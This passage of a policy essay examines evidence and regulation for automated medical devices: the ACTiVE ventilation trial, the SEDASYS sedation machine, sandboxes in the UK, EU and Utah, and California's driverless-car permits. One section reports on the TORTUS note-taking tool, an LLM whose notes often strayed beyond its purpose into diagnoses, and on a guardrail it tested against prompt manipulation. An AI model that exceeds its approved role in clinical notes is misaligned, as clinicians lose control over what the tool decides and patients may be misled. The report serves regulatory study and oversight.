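ACTiVE can't support The Bottom Line's conclusion that it "establishes safety" for automated closed-loop modes. Botta and colleagues designed it as a superiority trial, to find out whether the automatic mode would add 1.5 ventilator-free days. When a superiority trial finds no significant difference, the treatments may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to detect that one is worse. For example, a trial with ten patients in each group would usually find no significant difference even if one ventilator doubled the death rate.

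Researchers running a non-inferiority trial decide in advance how much worse a new treatment could be than the old one and still be acceptable, then check whether the data rule out a larger difference. If doctors would accept at most three extra deaths per 100 patients, the automatic mode would fail this test on ACTiVE's results. The hazard ratio for death was 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.25. Applied to the conventional group's death rate of 36.5%, that interval gives a range of roughly 32% to 43% for the automatic mode, or from about four fewer deaths per 100 patients to nearly seven more. If the two death rates were really equal, researchers would need about 8,000 patients for an 80% chance of ruling out three extra deaths per 100.

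PubMed labels the paper an "Equivalence Trial", which could mislead readers who don't check the protocol. Still, the result is reassuring about large dangers. Patients in the automatic group spent a median of 96% of their ventilated hours on the assigned mode, and an independent board was due to review complications, including deaths, collapsed lungs and severe hypoxaemia, every six months. A controller error that a nurse corrected in time might not have appeared among these complications.

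### Good care and scarce staff

ACTiVE gives better evidence that the mode doesn't improve on good conventional care. Survivors in the automatic group spent 0.7 days longer on the ventilator (confidence interval about 0 to 1.4 days). That makes the hoped-for saving of 1.5 days very unlikely, at least among survivors in hospitals like those in the trial.

Hamilton Medical's connection to the trial doesn't obviously explain the result. ZonMw, a Dutch public body, paid for the trial, and Botta and colleagues write that the company had no role in its design. The protocol lists Marcus Schultz, one of the trial's leaders, as affiliated with the company's research department, but any resulting bias would more likely have favoured the automatic mode.

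Many hospitals don't provide conventional care of this standard. Botta and colleagues write that staff adjust ventilators once an hour at best, and The Bottom Line suggests that automation could do more good where staff and expertise are scarce. This is plausible, since a controller can respond while the only nurse is with another patient. But ACTiVE took place in two rich countries, and its published results don't show whether the mode reduced staff workload.

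The Japanese experience is also a warning. Katayama and colleagues expected automation to reduce the burden on staff but found little evidence that it does. In nine of their successful cases, staff temporarily turned the automation off because they lacked experience with it. According to *Effect of automated versus conventional ventilation on mechanical power of ventilation*, the staff in INTELLiPOWER were extensively trained and already experienced with the mode. A hospital short of nurses may also be short of people who can spot a misleading carbon dioxide reading, or of the blood tests needed to check the reading. Testing the idea would require a trial in such hospitals, with their usual staffing.

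### Patients outside the evidence

ACTiVE excluded children, pregnant women, patients with a body mass index above 40, and patients on ECMO (a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body). It also excluded patients with restrictive lung disease, recent removal of part or all of a lung, or a neuromuscular disease that can prolong ventilation, such as Guillain–Barré syndrome, and patients whose oximeter readings were unreliable because of carbon monoxide poisoning or sickle cell disease.

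Some of these exclusions point to a known weakness in the controller. Carbon monoxide distorts the oximeter's reading, and ECMO can remove carbon dioxide before it reaches the lungs, so the exhaled level no longer shows how much the patient is producing. Neuromuscular disease raises a different problem, because these patients can need a ventilator for so long that including them would obscure the mode's effect on ventilator-free days. They may do well on the mode, but the trial provides no evidence either way.

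The manufacturer permits much wider use. The manual covers adults and children weighing at least 7 kg, including during transport, and does not list extreme obesity or neuromuscular disease as contraindications. A doctor could therefore follow the manual and still treat a patient unlike anyone in the trial. Even among eligible patients, the average result may not apply to those with the sickest lungs, for whom the Japanese doctors usually chose another mode.

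### Sold in Europe, investigational in the United States

INTELLiVENT-ASV was in open use in Europe before ACTiVE. The protocol describes both kinds of ventilation in the trial as widely used in standard care, and up to 9% of patients were already on the automatic mode when they were randomised. The CE mark evidently didn't require a trial showing that the mode helped patients. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of ACTiVE's registration, *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation Versus Conventional Ventilation on Duration and Quality*, describes the mode as available on commercial ventilators while evidence of clinical benefit was "lacking".

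The US FDA has cleared Hamilton ventilators with the older ASV mode. In an earlier application, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, Hamilton called its ASV ventilator substantially equivalent to existing models except for the new closed-loop controller.

Hamilton Medical (2020) announced that the FDA had included INTELLiVENT-ASV in the Breakthrough Devices Program, which aims to speed access to promising devices, and had granted an investigational device exemption for a trial in Europe and the United States. Neither the program nor the exemption allows ordinary sale. The company's EASiVENT trial was supposed to enrol 288 to 576 patients but stopped at 62, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *EASiVENT Study Comparing INTELLiVENT-ASV vs Non Automated Ventilation in Adult ICU Patients*, which lists no reason. The mode does not appear to have received FDA clearance since.

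## SEDASYS: sedation by machine under conditions of approval

SEDASYS was a machine that gave propofol, a fast-acting sedative, to patients having an endoscopy. It was not life support, but propofol can stop a patient's breathing. Europe and Canada approved the machine in May 2010. The FDA refused it that year, then approved it on 3 May 2013 with conditions that specified which patients it could treat, who had to be nearby and what evidence could get the main restriction lifted. Its maker, the Johnson & Johnson company Ethicon Endo-Surgery, withdrew it from sale in March 2016. The FDA's description of the machine mentions only fixed dosing rules, not machine learning.

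### Automatic reductions and manual increases

According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013), a clinician first entered a dose rate of up to 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The machine gave a loading dose over three minutes, then continued at the chosen rate. It monitored oxygen saturation, exhaled carbon dioxide, heart rate and blood pressure. To test whether the patient was still responsive, it played a sound, vibrated a handset and timed how long the patient took to squeeze it.

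| What the machine detected | What it did |
|---|---|
| Saturation below 96% | Raised oxygen to 8 litres a minute, from a default of 2 |
| Saturation of 92%, or signs of slow breathing (yellow alarm) | Paused the propofol, then resumed at a lower rate once the alarm cleared |
| Saturation of 88% or less | Raised oxygen to 12 litres a minute |
| Saturation of 85% or less, or no breathing (red alarm) | Stopped the propofol until a clinician restarted it |
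| Abnormal heart rate or blood pressure | Sounded an alarm but left the dose alone |

The last rule makes sense because low blood pressure during an endoscopy can come from a fainting reflex, in which case reducing the sedative may be the wrong response.

The machine could reduce or stop the drug automatically, but a person had to order any increase in the rate and then wait three minutes before ordering another. The patient's responses to the handset also limited the size of each increase.

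Clinicians could also press a button to give an extra dose to a patient in discomfort. For a 70 kg patient, this delivered 17.5 mg in 14 seconds, an amount that would take over three minutes at the maximum starting rate. The machine enforced a 90-second gap between presses. If the patient had stopped breathing, it warned the clinician but still allowed the dose, so the rule against deepening sedation applied only to the software. Blocking the button during a red alarm would sometimes have been a nuisance, since a displaced breathing sensor can make it look as if the patient isn't breathing. In the main trial, clinicians used the button in 77% of colonoscopies done with the machine.

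### From an anaesthetist at the controls to none in the room

Ethicon withdrew expert supervision in steps. It first tested SEDASYS on 96 patients in the United States and Belgium, with an anaesthetist present every time. The anaesthetist operated the machine for the first half of the patients, and a gastroenterologist and nurse operated it for the rest. The FDA considered these results good enough for the main trial to go ahead without an anaesthetist present.

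The order was sensible, but few patients took part. Although none of the 48 patients whom the doctor and nurse sedated had a serious sedation injury, the true rate of such injuries could have been as high as 6%. One of the 96 patients failed to respond to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle for two minutes, a sign of much deeper sedation than intended.

The main trial randomised 1,000 patients at eight centres between March and October 2007. Of these, 496 had SEDASYS and 504 had the usual sedation, midazolam with an opioid. In both groups a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction.

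The main outcome combined how far oxygen saturation fell below 90% with how long it stayed there, ignoring drops that lasted 15 seconds or less. A patient who spent 20 seconds at 85% would score 5 × 20 = 100.

| Outcome | Colonoscopy, SEDASYS | Colonoscopy, usual sedation | Upper endoscopy, SEDASYS | Upper endoscopy, usual sedation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
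| Patients with low oxygen | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |

The colonoscopy result was statistically significant, but the result for upper endoscopy, in which the tube goes down the throat, was not. Two of the eight centres accounted for about 82% of the total low-oxygen score among colonoscopy patients on usual sedation, but the FDA found that the difference remained significant without those centres.

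Patients on SEDASYS stopped breathing about as often as those in the comparison group, but their oxygen saturation fell less. Extra oxygen probably explains part of this difference. The researchers gave everyone at least 2 litres a minute to make the comparison fair, but SEDASYS automatically raised the flow when saturation began to fall. A patient with more oxygen in the lungs can go longer without breathing before saturation drops. The smaller fall is a real benefit, but it does not show that the machine controlled sedation better, and a simple device that adjusted only the oxygen might have achieved some of the same benefit.

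Sedation became deeper than intended in 12 patients on SEDASYS and five on usual sedation. These numbers are so small that the difference could be due to chance. No patient on SEDASYS died or was admitted to hospital. After colonoscopy, patients on SEDASYS recovered from sedation in an average of 2.7 minutes, compared with 6.3 minutes for those on usual sedation.

### The refusal and an appeal that nobody decided

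In May 2009, a panel of outside advisers voted 8–2 to recommend approval with conditions. But the FDA's device centre told Ethicon on 26 February 2010 that it could not approve the machine, and formally denied approval on 26 October. *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), the FDA's notice of a hearing on Ethicon's appeal, describes the dispute.

The centre objected mainly to the cases of deep sedation. Five patients on SEDASYS had reached general anaesthesia, compared with one on usual sedation, and the centre called this a "serious safety signal". Propofol's label reserves the drug for people trained in general anaesthesia, but Ethicon wanted gastroenterologists and nurses to give it. Ethicon replied that the five episodes were brief and that none of those patients had stopped breathing or lost oxygen. The centre also objected that no study had tested whether Ethicon's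 proposed training improved patients' outcomes. Ethicon argued that the trial had, because its investigators had received training beforehand.

The FDA and Ethicon also disagreed about the comparison group. The FDA wanted a comparison with propofol given by trained anaesthesia staff without the machine. According to The Hospitalist's *FDA Review of Propofol Administration Device in Limbo*, the agency wrote in its denial letter that it otherwise could not assess the machine's "distinct risks". Ethicon had chosen midazolam and an opioid for the comparison because SEDASYS was supposed to replace them.

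Ethicon's comparison was right for a clinic that already used midazolam and had no anaesthetist. But a clinic thinking of replacing its anaesthetist with the machine would need the FDA's comparison, and the trial provided no evidence on that choice.

A nine-member panel was due to hear the appeal on 14 December 2011, but Ethicon withdrew it on 28 November, according to a second FDA notice with the same title. The panel therefore never ruled on the scientific dispute. The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J’s Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input* reports that the FDA had agreed to review the application again.

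The 2013 approval still rested mainly on the 2007 trial. Ethicon had added a training programme from an independent anaesthesia society and accepted a requirement that an anaesthesia professional be on site. The FDA had not received the comparison it had asked for, so it limited the risk by restricting access.

### The conditions

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults who were healthy or had only mild illness; not pregnant or breastfeeding |
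| Procedures | Colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, under minimal to moderate sedation |
| Operator | A trained member of a doctor-led team, with no other part in the procedure |
| Backup | Someone trained in general anaesthesia, on site and able to respond to an emergency |
| Training | Propofol's effects, high-risk patients, levels of sedation, carbon dioxide monitoring, and blocked or weak breathing |
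| Studies after approval | One of responses to alarms and one of rescues in ordinary practice |

The training combined an online course with five simulated emergencies. Ethicon also had to write the backup requirement into its contracts with hospitals and clinics.

The advisers had voted 6–4 for an age limit of 70, but the FDA and Ethicon relied on the patient's general health instead. One adviser proposed excluding upper endoscopy, but nobody seconded the motion. The FDA based its findings mainly on colonoscopy, arguing that the longer sedation should reveal more problems. In the trial, though, low oxygen was more than twice as common in SEDASYS patients having upper endoscopy, for which the evidence was weaker, as in those having colonoscopy.

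The results of the required studies would determine whether the anaesthesia professional was still required. The first study was to enrol 866 patients and record how staff responded to every low-oxygen alarm. A single confirmed failure to respond would have kept that requirement in place.

The second was to enrol 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue one by hand after the team had failed. Two rescues would have kept the restriction, as would one if poor training had caused it. The size follows from the limit the FDA wanted to test, one rescue per 1,000 patients. At exactly that rate, 7,430 patients would need about 7.4 rescues on average, and the chance of seeing no more than one is:

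(1 + 7.43) × e^−7.43 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

A machine that passed would therefore very probably have had a true rescue rate below the limit. The test was also hard to pass. Even if SEDASYS had a true rate of one rescue per 5,000 patients, a fifth of the limit, it would have had about a 44% chance of failing.

### The anaesthetists' case

The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed the device before the FDA's first decision. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, the society was concerned that there was too little safety data, that the machine's oxygen and carbon dioxide measurements had limits, and that the machine could not prevent or manage loss of consciousness.

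In its 2009 announcement, *FDA Advisory Panel Recommends Approval of the SEDASYS(R) System*, Ethicon argued that most gastroenterologists had little access to anaesthetists. It also cited the machine's automatic response to oversedation, which included telling the patient to take a deep breath.

Both sides had money at stake, but the anaesthetists were right that SEDASYS couldn't open a blocked throat or push air into the lungs, and better software couldn't have changed that. The machine could stop the pump and supply oxygen. Ethicon's best reply was that propofol wears off quickly, so stopping it early would usually be enough. The trial supports this for the patients it included, but the 496 people sedated with the machine were too few to show how often a patient would need rescue.

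### Why Ethicon stopped selling it

*The Sinking of Sedasys*, from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses, gives mainly commercial reasons for the withdrawal. Ethicon denied that safety played a part and said it was moving investment to products with better growth prospects. Johnson & Johnson was cutting jobs and restructuring its device business, and an insider told the *Wall Street Journal* that interest had never met expectations.

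The way insurers paid for endoscopy made the machine hard to sell. Sedation with SEDASYS cost $150–200 a case, compared with $600–2,000 with an anaesthesia professional. But the professional normally billed separately, while the clinic had to cover SEDASYS out of its fixed payment for the endoscopy. A clinic could therefore pay up to $200,000 for a machine and lose money on each use. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California found that the machine also took longer to set up and began reserving it for patients who were hard to sedate by other means.

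The one serious safety problem was deteriorating plastic in the control unit, not the dosing rules. Ethicon began a Class 1 recall, the most serious kind, in May 2015, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, a copy of the FDA's record. Hospitals had disinfected the unit with methods that the instructions didn't include, and the plastic had deteriorated. The sedation trial was poorly suited to finding a fault like this, which depends on how staff clean a machine between patients. AORN's account of the withdrawal of SEDASYS doesn't connect it with the recall.

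The safety conditions may still have hurt sales. A clinic that had to keep an anaesthesia professional on site saved less by buying the machine, and many of its patients were too ill to qualify. MIT Technology Review also says the anaesthetists' opposition had already weakened the product.

### A restriction that outlived the product

The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both studies as terminated. The alarm study had enrolled 51 of its planned 866 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*. The studies did not establish whether the anaesthesia professional could safely leave, and SEDASYS never gained the wider access that their results might have allowed.

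The FDA's approach was still good. Ten years before its guidance on closed-loop devices, the agency specified the restriction, the evidence that might remove it and the result that would keep it in place. This is close to expanding permission in steps, although passing both studies would only have allowed the FDA to reconsider the restriction.

The weakness was that the evidence depended on a product that might not sell. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle used SEDASYS in more than 8,000 procedures, more than the larger study's planned enrolment. AORN reports that the hospital was satisfied with the machine, but not how often anaesthetists had to step in. If the FDA had required every hospital to count rescues from its first patient, it might have had useful evidence by the time Ethicon withdrew. One busy hospital could not represent all the others, but its results would have been far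 more informative than an alarm study of 51 patients.

Regulators could set conditions for intensive care devices in the same way, but those devices couldn't rely on the same fallback mode. SEDASYS sedated fairly healthy people who could usually breathe well once the propofol wore off, so stopping the pump was normally the safe choice. Stopping a vasopressor can be dangerous, so a regulator would have to test how quickly the person on site could restore treatment before allowing that person to move further away.

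## Regulators' sandboxes in the UK, the EU and Utah

The FDA attached its conditions to SEDASYS after reviewing a finished product. In a regulatory sandbox, a legal scheme rather than a technical test environment, a regulator usually gets involved earlier and supervises limited testing. The schemes in the UK, the EU and the US state of Utah permit very different things. Utah's allows an AI to prescribe drugs, whereas an AI in the UK's can't influence anyone's care. Almost all the products tested in the UK and Utah are learned systems, and none controls life support.

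| Scheme | What it permits | Can the AI affect patients? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Airlock | Testing and discussion with the regulator | No | About five months of testing in the second round |
| EU regulatory sandbox | Development and testing under a plan agreed with a national authority | Yes, if the plan includes real-world testing | Set by the plan |
| EU real-world testing outside a sandbox | Testing on people who have consented | Yes, if its outputs can be reversed and disregarded | Six months, plus six more if needed |
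| Utah agreement | A service to patients that state rules would otherwise restrict | Yes | 12 months for the first prescribing pilot |

### The UK's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, started the AI Airlock in 2024. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), about 40 developers applied for the pilot and the agency chose five. It looked for products that were new, might benefit patients, raised a regulatory problem and were ready to test. Applicants didn't have to show that their product was safe. One of the five developers became insolvent and the other four finished. For the second round, the agency chose seven of 51 applicants, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

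The Airlock has three test environments. The simulation environment is a workshop in which regulators, doctors, engineers and patients discuss invented scenarios; it does not use virtual patients. In the virtual environment, the product runs on real or synthetic data. In the real-world environment, it runs where staff would normally use it, but separately from patients' care.

Four of the seven products in the Airlock's second round were on the simulation-only track, which consisted of a workshop. The other three, called multi-environment candidates, also had virtual and real-world tests. A learned ventilator policy could therefore complete the simulation-only track without ever choosing a setting for a simulated lung. The real-world tests are not clinical investigations, and in the second round they used past or synthetic data, so everything in the Airlock counts as restricted use.

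None of the 11 products that finished either round involved life support. Those from the pilot worked on radiology reports, clinical guidelines, cancer records and the monitoring of other hospital AI. Those from the second round wrote consultation notes, summarised hospital stays, supported weight loss, assessed skin lesions, detected genetic eye disease and, in two cases, examined tissue slides for cancer.

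The MHRA distinguishes sandboxes that offer another way to reach the market from those that identify gaps in the rules. The Airlock is the second kind, so a company that completes it still needs the usual approval to sell its product.

The UK's health department is giving the Airlock £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026). The IntelliLung project has about €1.2 million a year to develop and study a single ventilator system, so the Airlock could not pay for many hospital studies of that kind.

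### A note-taking system that exceeded its purpose

TORTUS, one of the three multi-environment products, listens to a consultation and uses a large language model to write the clinical note. Its maker wanted to know when such a tool goes beyond taking notes and begins to influence medical decisions, which could put it in a stricter regulatory class.

The company tested two safeguards. The Shell finds and removes content the model has made up, and the Context Guardrail is meant to stop people from manipulating the model with hostile instructions. Both worked in virtual tests. The company then ran the system in shadow mode under real conditions. The Shell still worked, but the Context Guardrail made no significant difference because real users weren't trying to manipulate the model.

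About 39% of real-world notes showed signs of content outside the product's purpose, such as a possible diagnosis, without active safeguards, compared with 20% with them. Most of the drop presumably came from the Shell, since the other safeguard had so little effect in real use. The MHRA concludes that a disclaimer can't keep a language model within its stated purpose. The safeguards' results are also fairly discouraging, because one note in five still showed the problem.

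TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in real-world use. If this means 98.9% of the statements in its notes were correct, and errors are independent, a note with 30 statements has about a 28% chance of containing an error. Workshop participants shared the FDA's concern that people check a reliable system less carefully.

The Context Guardrail's result matters for ventilators because developers can easily test the wrong faults. A controller might handle an unplugged oximeter correctly and still raise the oxygen to its maximum when a sleeping patient's signal becomes poor, as the O2matic did. Testers need to take some of the faults they test from hospital records as well as from engineers' lists.

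### Choosing the comparison and watching the users

The June 2026 findings on performance evaluation come mainly from the two products that examine tissue slides. One, Octopath, marked 32% more dividing cells than pathologists, and chemical staining suggested that a high proportion of its detections were real. If testers treat the pathologists' count as correct, they will score the software as wrong whenever it finds a real dividing cell that the pathologists missed.

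The MHRA still expects developers to report standard measures such as sensitivity and specificity, but it wants them to justify their choice of measures and comparison. It suggests that measures of agreement may suit cases with no reliable correct answer. The lack of a reliable answer is a harder problem for learned ventilator systems. IntelliLung's study measures how well doctors' settings match the system's recommendations, but no laboratory test can show which was right when they differ.

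The agency also found that a statistically detectable change is not always clinically important. With enough data, a hospital could detect that an oxygen controller's time in range had fallen from 85.0% to 84.8%, which would probably harm nobody. A new fault that sent one patient a month to maximum flow would matter much more, but might take a long time to detect statistically.

Human oversight can also get worse after approval. In the pilot, Newton's Tree tested a monitoring service on 180 reports at two hospital sites and found a pattern of over-reliance on the AI at one of them. Participants in the second round considered tracking how long users spend reviewing an output and how much they edit it. For a closed-loop device, the equivalent measures would be how quickly staff respond to alarms and how often they override the controller, which the SAVE-O2 AI investigators did not report.

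### Predetermined change control plans

Regulators normally assess one version of a device, and a significant change requires another assessment. This is awkward for machine-learning systems, which their makers may want to retrain as patients and treatments change. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker update a device within limits agreed beforehand. The plan specifies which changes are allowed, what can trigger them, what tests the new version must pass, and how to return to the old version if something goes wrong.

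Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that drafts discharge summaries, had one of the more detailed plans in the Airlock, covering changes to the prompt, the reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring settings. Staff monitor the tool for invented or missing content and for statements that its sources don't support. A planned change can go ahead only if the new version meets set thresholds on the same measures.

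Suppose a learned oxygen controller keeps patients' oxygen levels in the target range 85% of the time. Its update plan might let the maker retrain it on new patients if the new version passes every fault test and loses no more than one percentage point of time in range. If the maker compares each version only with the previous one, five updates could lower the figure to 80% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one the regulator first approved would prevent this. The MHRA recommends that guidance on significant changes cover their cumulative effect.

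Removing the step in which a clinician confirms each setting turns an advisory ventilator system into a closed-loop one. DeepX Health, which makes the skin-lesion tool, used a workshop to explore whether a plan could cover gradual reductions in clinicians' confirmation. The MHRA points out that such a change may alter the product's risk, and even its regulatory class, without changing the model. For a ventilator, it should require a new application, because tests in which a clinician confirms every setting can't show how the system performs without that confirmation.

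The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. UK law did not provide for them during the second round's testing, but a draft regulation would allow them for products overseen by Approved Bodies, the organisations that assess higher-risk devices for the British market. Those products would include ventilators. O2matic's manufacturer already updates its algorithm every year, and a plan would show, before those updates reach patients, what they may change.

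### Testing under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to its risk. Medical AI that needs an independent assessment before sale generally counts as high-risk if it is a safety component or a product in its own right. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that a component qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, so a learned ventilator controller would almost certainly qualify.

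Articles 57 to 59 of the Act deal with regulatory sandboxes. Every member state must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original Act required, though countries can share one. The developer and a national authority agree on a plan for a limited period of development and testing before the product goes on sale. The plan can include supervised testing in real-world conditions.

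Some sandbox projects of substantial public interest, including ones to improve health care, may also reuse personal data collected for other purposes. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, this use of the data can't lead to decisions that affect the people it came from. Researchers could therefore use old intensive care records to train a ventilator policy, but not to choose ventilator settings for the patients in those records.

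Articles 60 and 61, which cover real-world testing outside a sandbox, previously applied to a list of uses such as recruitment and law enforcement. The Omnibus extended them to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, which Osborne Clarke says include medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives 2 August 2026 as the extension's start date.

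The developer must submit a test plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. Qualified people must oversee the test. The developer must report serious incidents, and must suspend the test if it can't reduce the danger immediately. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the AI's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

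That last condition is hard to apply to life support. A nurse can undo a ventilator setting but not the lung injury caused by hours of oversized breaths. An advisory system could meet the condition easily, because a clinician can ignore its advice. A closed-loop controller might meet the condition only if someone at the bedside could take over before it did lasting harm.

Consent is another obstacle because Article 61 requires informed consent from the person before the test, and many ventilated patients are sedated or too ill to give it. Staff in the ACTiVE trial asked for consent only after randomising patients, which would not satisfy Article 61. A legal representative can withdraw someone from a test under Article 60, but Article 61 doesn't clearly allow the representative to consent for them.

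Companies with approval under Article 60 of the AI Act must still follow other EU and national law on testing medical devices, including any ethics review those laws require. A company that wanted to try an unapproved ventilator controller on patients would have to follow the rules for a clinical investigation, even if the AI authority had approved its plan by not answering. EU device law allows researchers to seek consent later in some emergency studies, so intensive care researchers need guidance on how the two laws apply together.

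The Omnibus also delayed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI. For AI in regulated products, they now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Omnibus removed machinery from the group of products directly subject to these requirements but left medical devices in it. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify which requirements it can limit because a product's own safety law already gives equal protection.

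A system on sale before the 2028 deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, provided its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For other systems, the exemption gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the device safer. Medical device law would still apply to these systems.

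### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah's scheme goes further because it can change which rules apply to a service for real patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can make agreements that adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. The office must work with the agency that regulates the industry to do this.

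In January 2026, Utah announced a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for long-term conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company limited the service to 191 common drugs. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and physicians then review a random sample of about 10%, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an analysis by the law firm Dinsmore.

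Doctronic claims its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians refuse a renewal. If they refuse one request in 100, a program that approved everything would also match them 99% of the time but would miss every patient who should stop the drug.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the state's AI office on 20 April 2026 to recommend suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This addressed the immediate concern well but didn't settle whether the AI should later renew prescriptions without that review.

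Nolla Health's pilot covers new prescriptions and began on 5 October 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Doctronic's AI renews a drug that a clinician has already chosen, whereas Nolla's chooses an acne treatment itself. In an earlier press release carried by the Miami Herald, Nolla described treatment plans that clinicians reviewed, but Becker's Hospital Review reports that this review will now decrease. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

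Utah couldn't do the same on its own for an unapproved ventilator controller. A state can relax its own rules on who may prescribe, but a company would still need the FDA's permission to test a significant-risk device on patients.

### Whether the same counts would suit a ventilator

Nolla's stages make some sense for acne. A poor choice of cream usually causes only mild harm, and a physician who reads the case a few days later can still change the treatment. With a ventilator, a weekly sample of records might show a slow decline in performance, but it couldn't replace someone at the bedside.

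Having a physician approve every decision wouldn't work for a closed-loop controller. The O2matic can adjust oxygen every second, or 86,400 times a day. Requiring approval for each change would turn it into an advisory system, and treating 100 patients that way would provide little evidence of how it behaves on its own. For the first patients, a ventilator trial would need a clinician watching at the bedside while the controller runs automatically within narrow limits.

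The total number of patients can also be misleading. Suppose a hospital tests a ventilator controller on 500 people, of whom 470 are recovering from routine surgery, 20 have ARDS and 10 have a brain injury. The controller has had very little testing on the patients who are hardest to ventilate. Doctronic's separate count for each class of drug is a better model. A ventilator trial could count patients with lung injury, COPD, brain injury and weaning separately, and keep close supervision for any group that hadn't reached its required number.

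Even 100 patients in each group would be too few to rule out uncommon but serious harm. Any decision to reduce supervision should also depend on what happened to the patients, not only on how many there were. The larger study planned for SEDASYS had a clearer rule, under which two rescues by an anaesthesia professional would have kept the restriction in place.

### Participation is not proof of safety

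The best argument for sandboxes is that they let regulators find problems before writing permanent rules or approving a product. Without putting any patient at risk, the TORTUS tests showed the MHRA that a safeguard could succeed in virtual testing and make no difference in use. Sandboxes can also help small companies with little experience of regulation. About three quarters of the second round's applicants were micro or small enterprises. A developer of a learned ventilator policy could use a scheme like the Airlock to find out what evidence regulators expect before spending years on a trial.

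Utah's approach has the different advantage of giving the state evidence from real patients through a limited pilot, provided the state counts the errors and is willing to stop. If Utah had banned AI prescribing, it would learn nothing about how well it works, and if it had allowed it without conditions, it might learn only after many patients had been harmed.

Hospitals or patients may mistake participation for proof that a product is safe. Singh and colleagues warned that joining a regulatory sandbox is not technical validation, and people could make that mistake with all three schemes. In the Airlock, companies write their own case studies, and in the pilot they also supplied the virtual test environments. TORTUS's maker could truthfully advertise that its product had completed the programme, even though a fifth of the notes still showed signs that the product had exceeded its purpose.

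In the EU, a developer can ask for written proof of what it successfully did in a sandbox, and the authority also writes an exit report. Article 57 requires the organisations that assess products to take both documents "positively into account" to speed up approval. Giving them this weight is reasonable if the exit report contains good measurements, but risky if it mainly shows that the company followed its plan.

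The Utah Department of Commerce says that it promotes no company, but also that it evaluates whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief". A patient could easily read an agreement granting this relief as a finding that the AI is safe, although the pilot is meant to help determine whether it is.

Regulators could reduce the confusion by publishing each product's tests, the data used and the failures found. The MHRA planned to publish the seven case studies from the second round separately, which would provide some of this information. For a ventilator controller, the most useful fact to publish would be whether it controlled a ventilator during the programme.

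## Driverless cars and California's permit stages

Utah reduces physicians' checks on an AI prescriber as the system treats more patients. California also phases out human supervision of driverless cars, but it requires a separate permit for each stage. The cars' software relies heavily on machine learning, for example to recognise pedestrians and predict where they will walk. Unlike any of the learned controllers for life support described so far, learned driving software has reached open use.

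### Three permits and who may ride

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits. The table lists the main requirements for an ordinary driverless car, taken from the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Permit | Who supervises | Testing required first | Who may ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver in the driver's seat | Controlled tests that imitate the intended roads and conditions | Staff and unpaid members of the public |
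| Testing without a driver | Remote staff | 50,000 miles with a test driver | Staff and unpaid members of the public |
| Deployment | Remote staff | Another 50,000 miles without a driver | The public |

To charge passengers, a robotaxi company must also satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), whose separate requirements did not change, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

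Test drivers must be able to take over immediately, and their training must suit their experience and the maturity of the software. Hospitals could sensibly apply the same rule to clinicians who supervise an early controller. Companies must also report every time a test driver takes over because the system failed, even if a simulation suggests no crash would have followed.

Before a car can run without a driver inside, the company needs a link to monitor it and talk to passengers. Remote staff must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the car.

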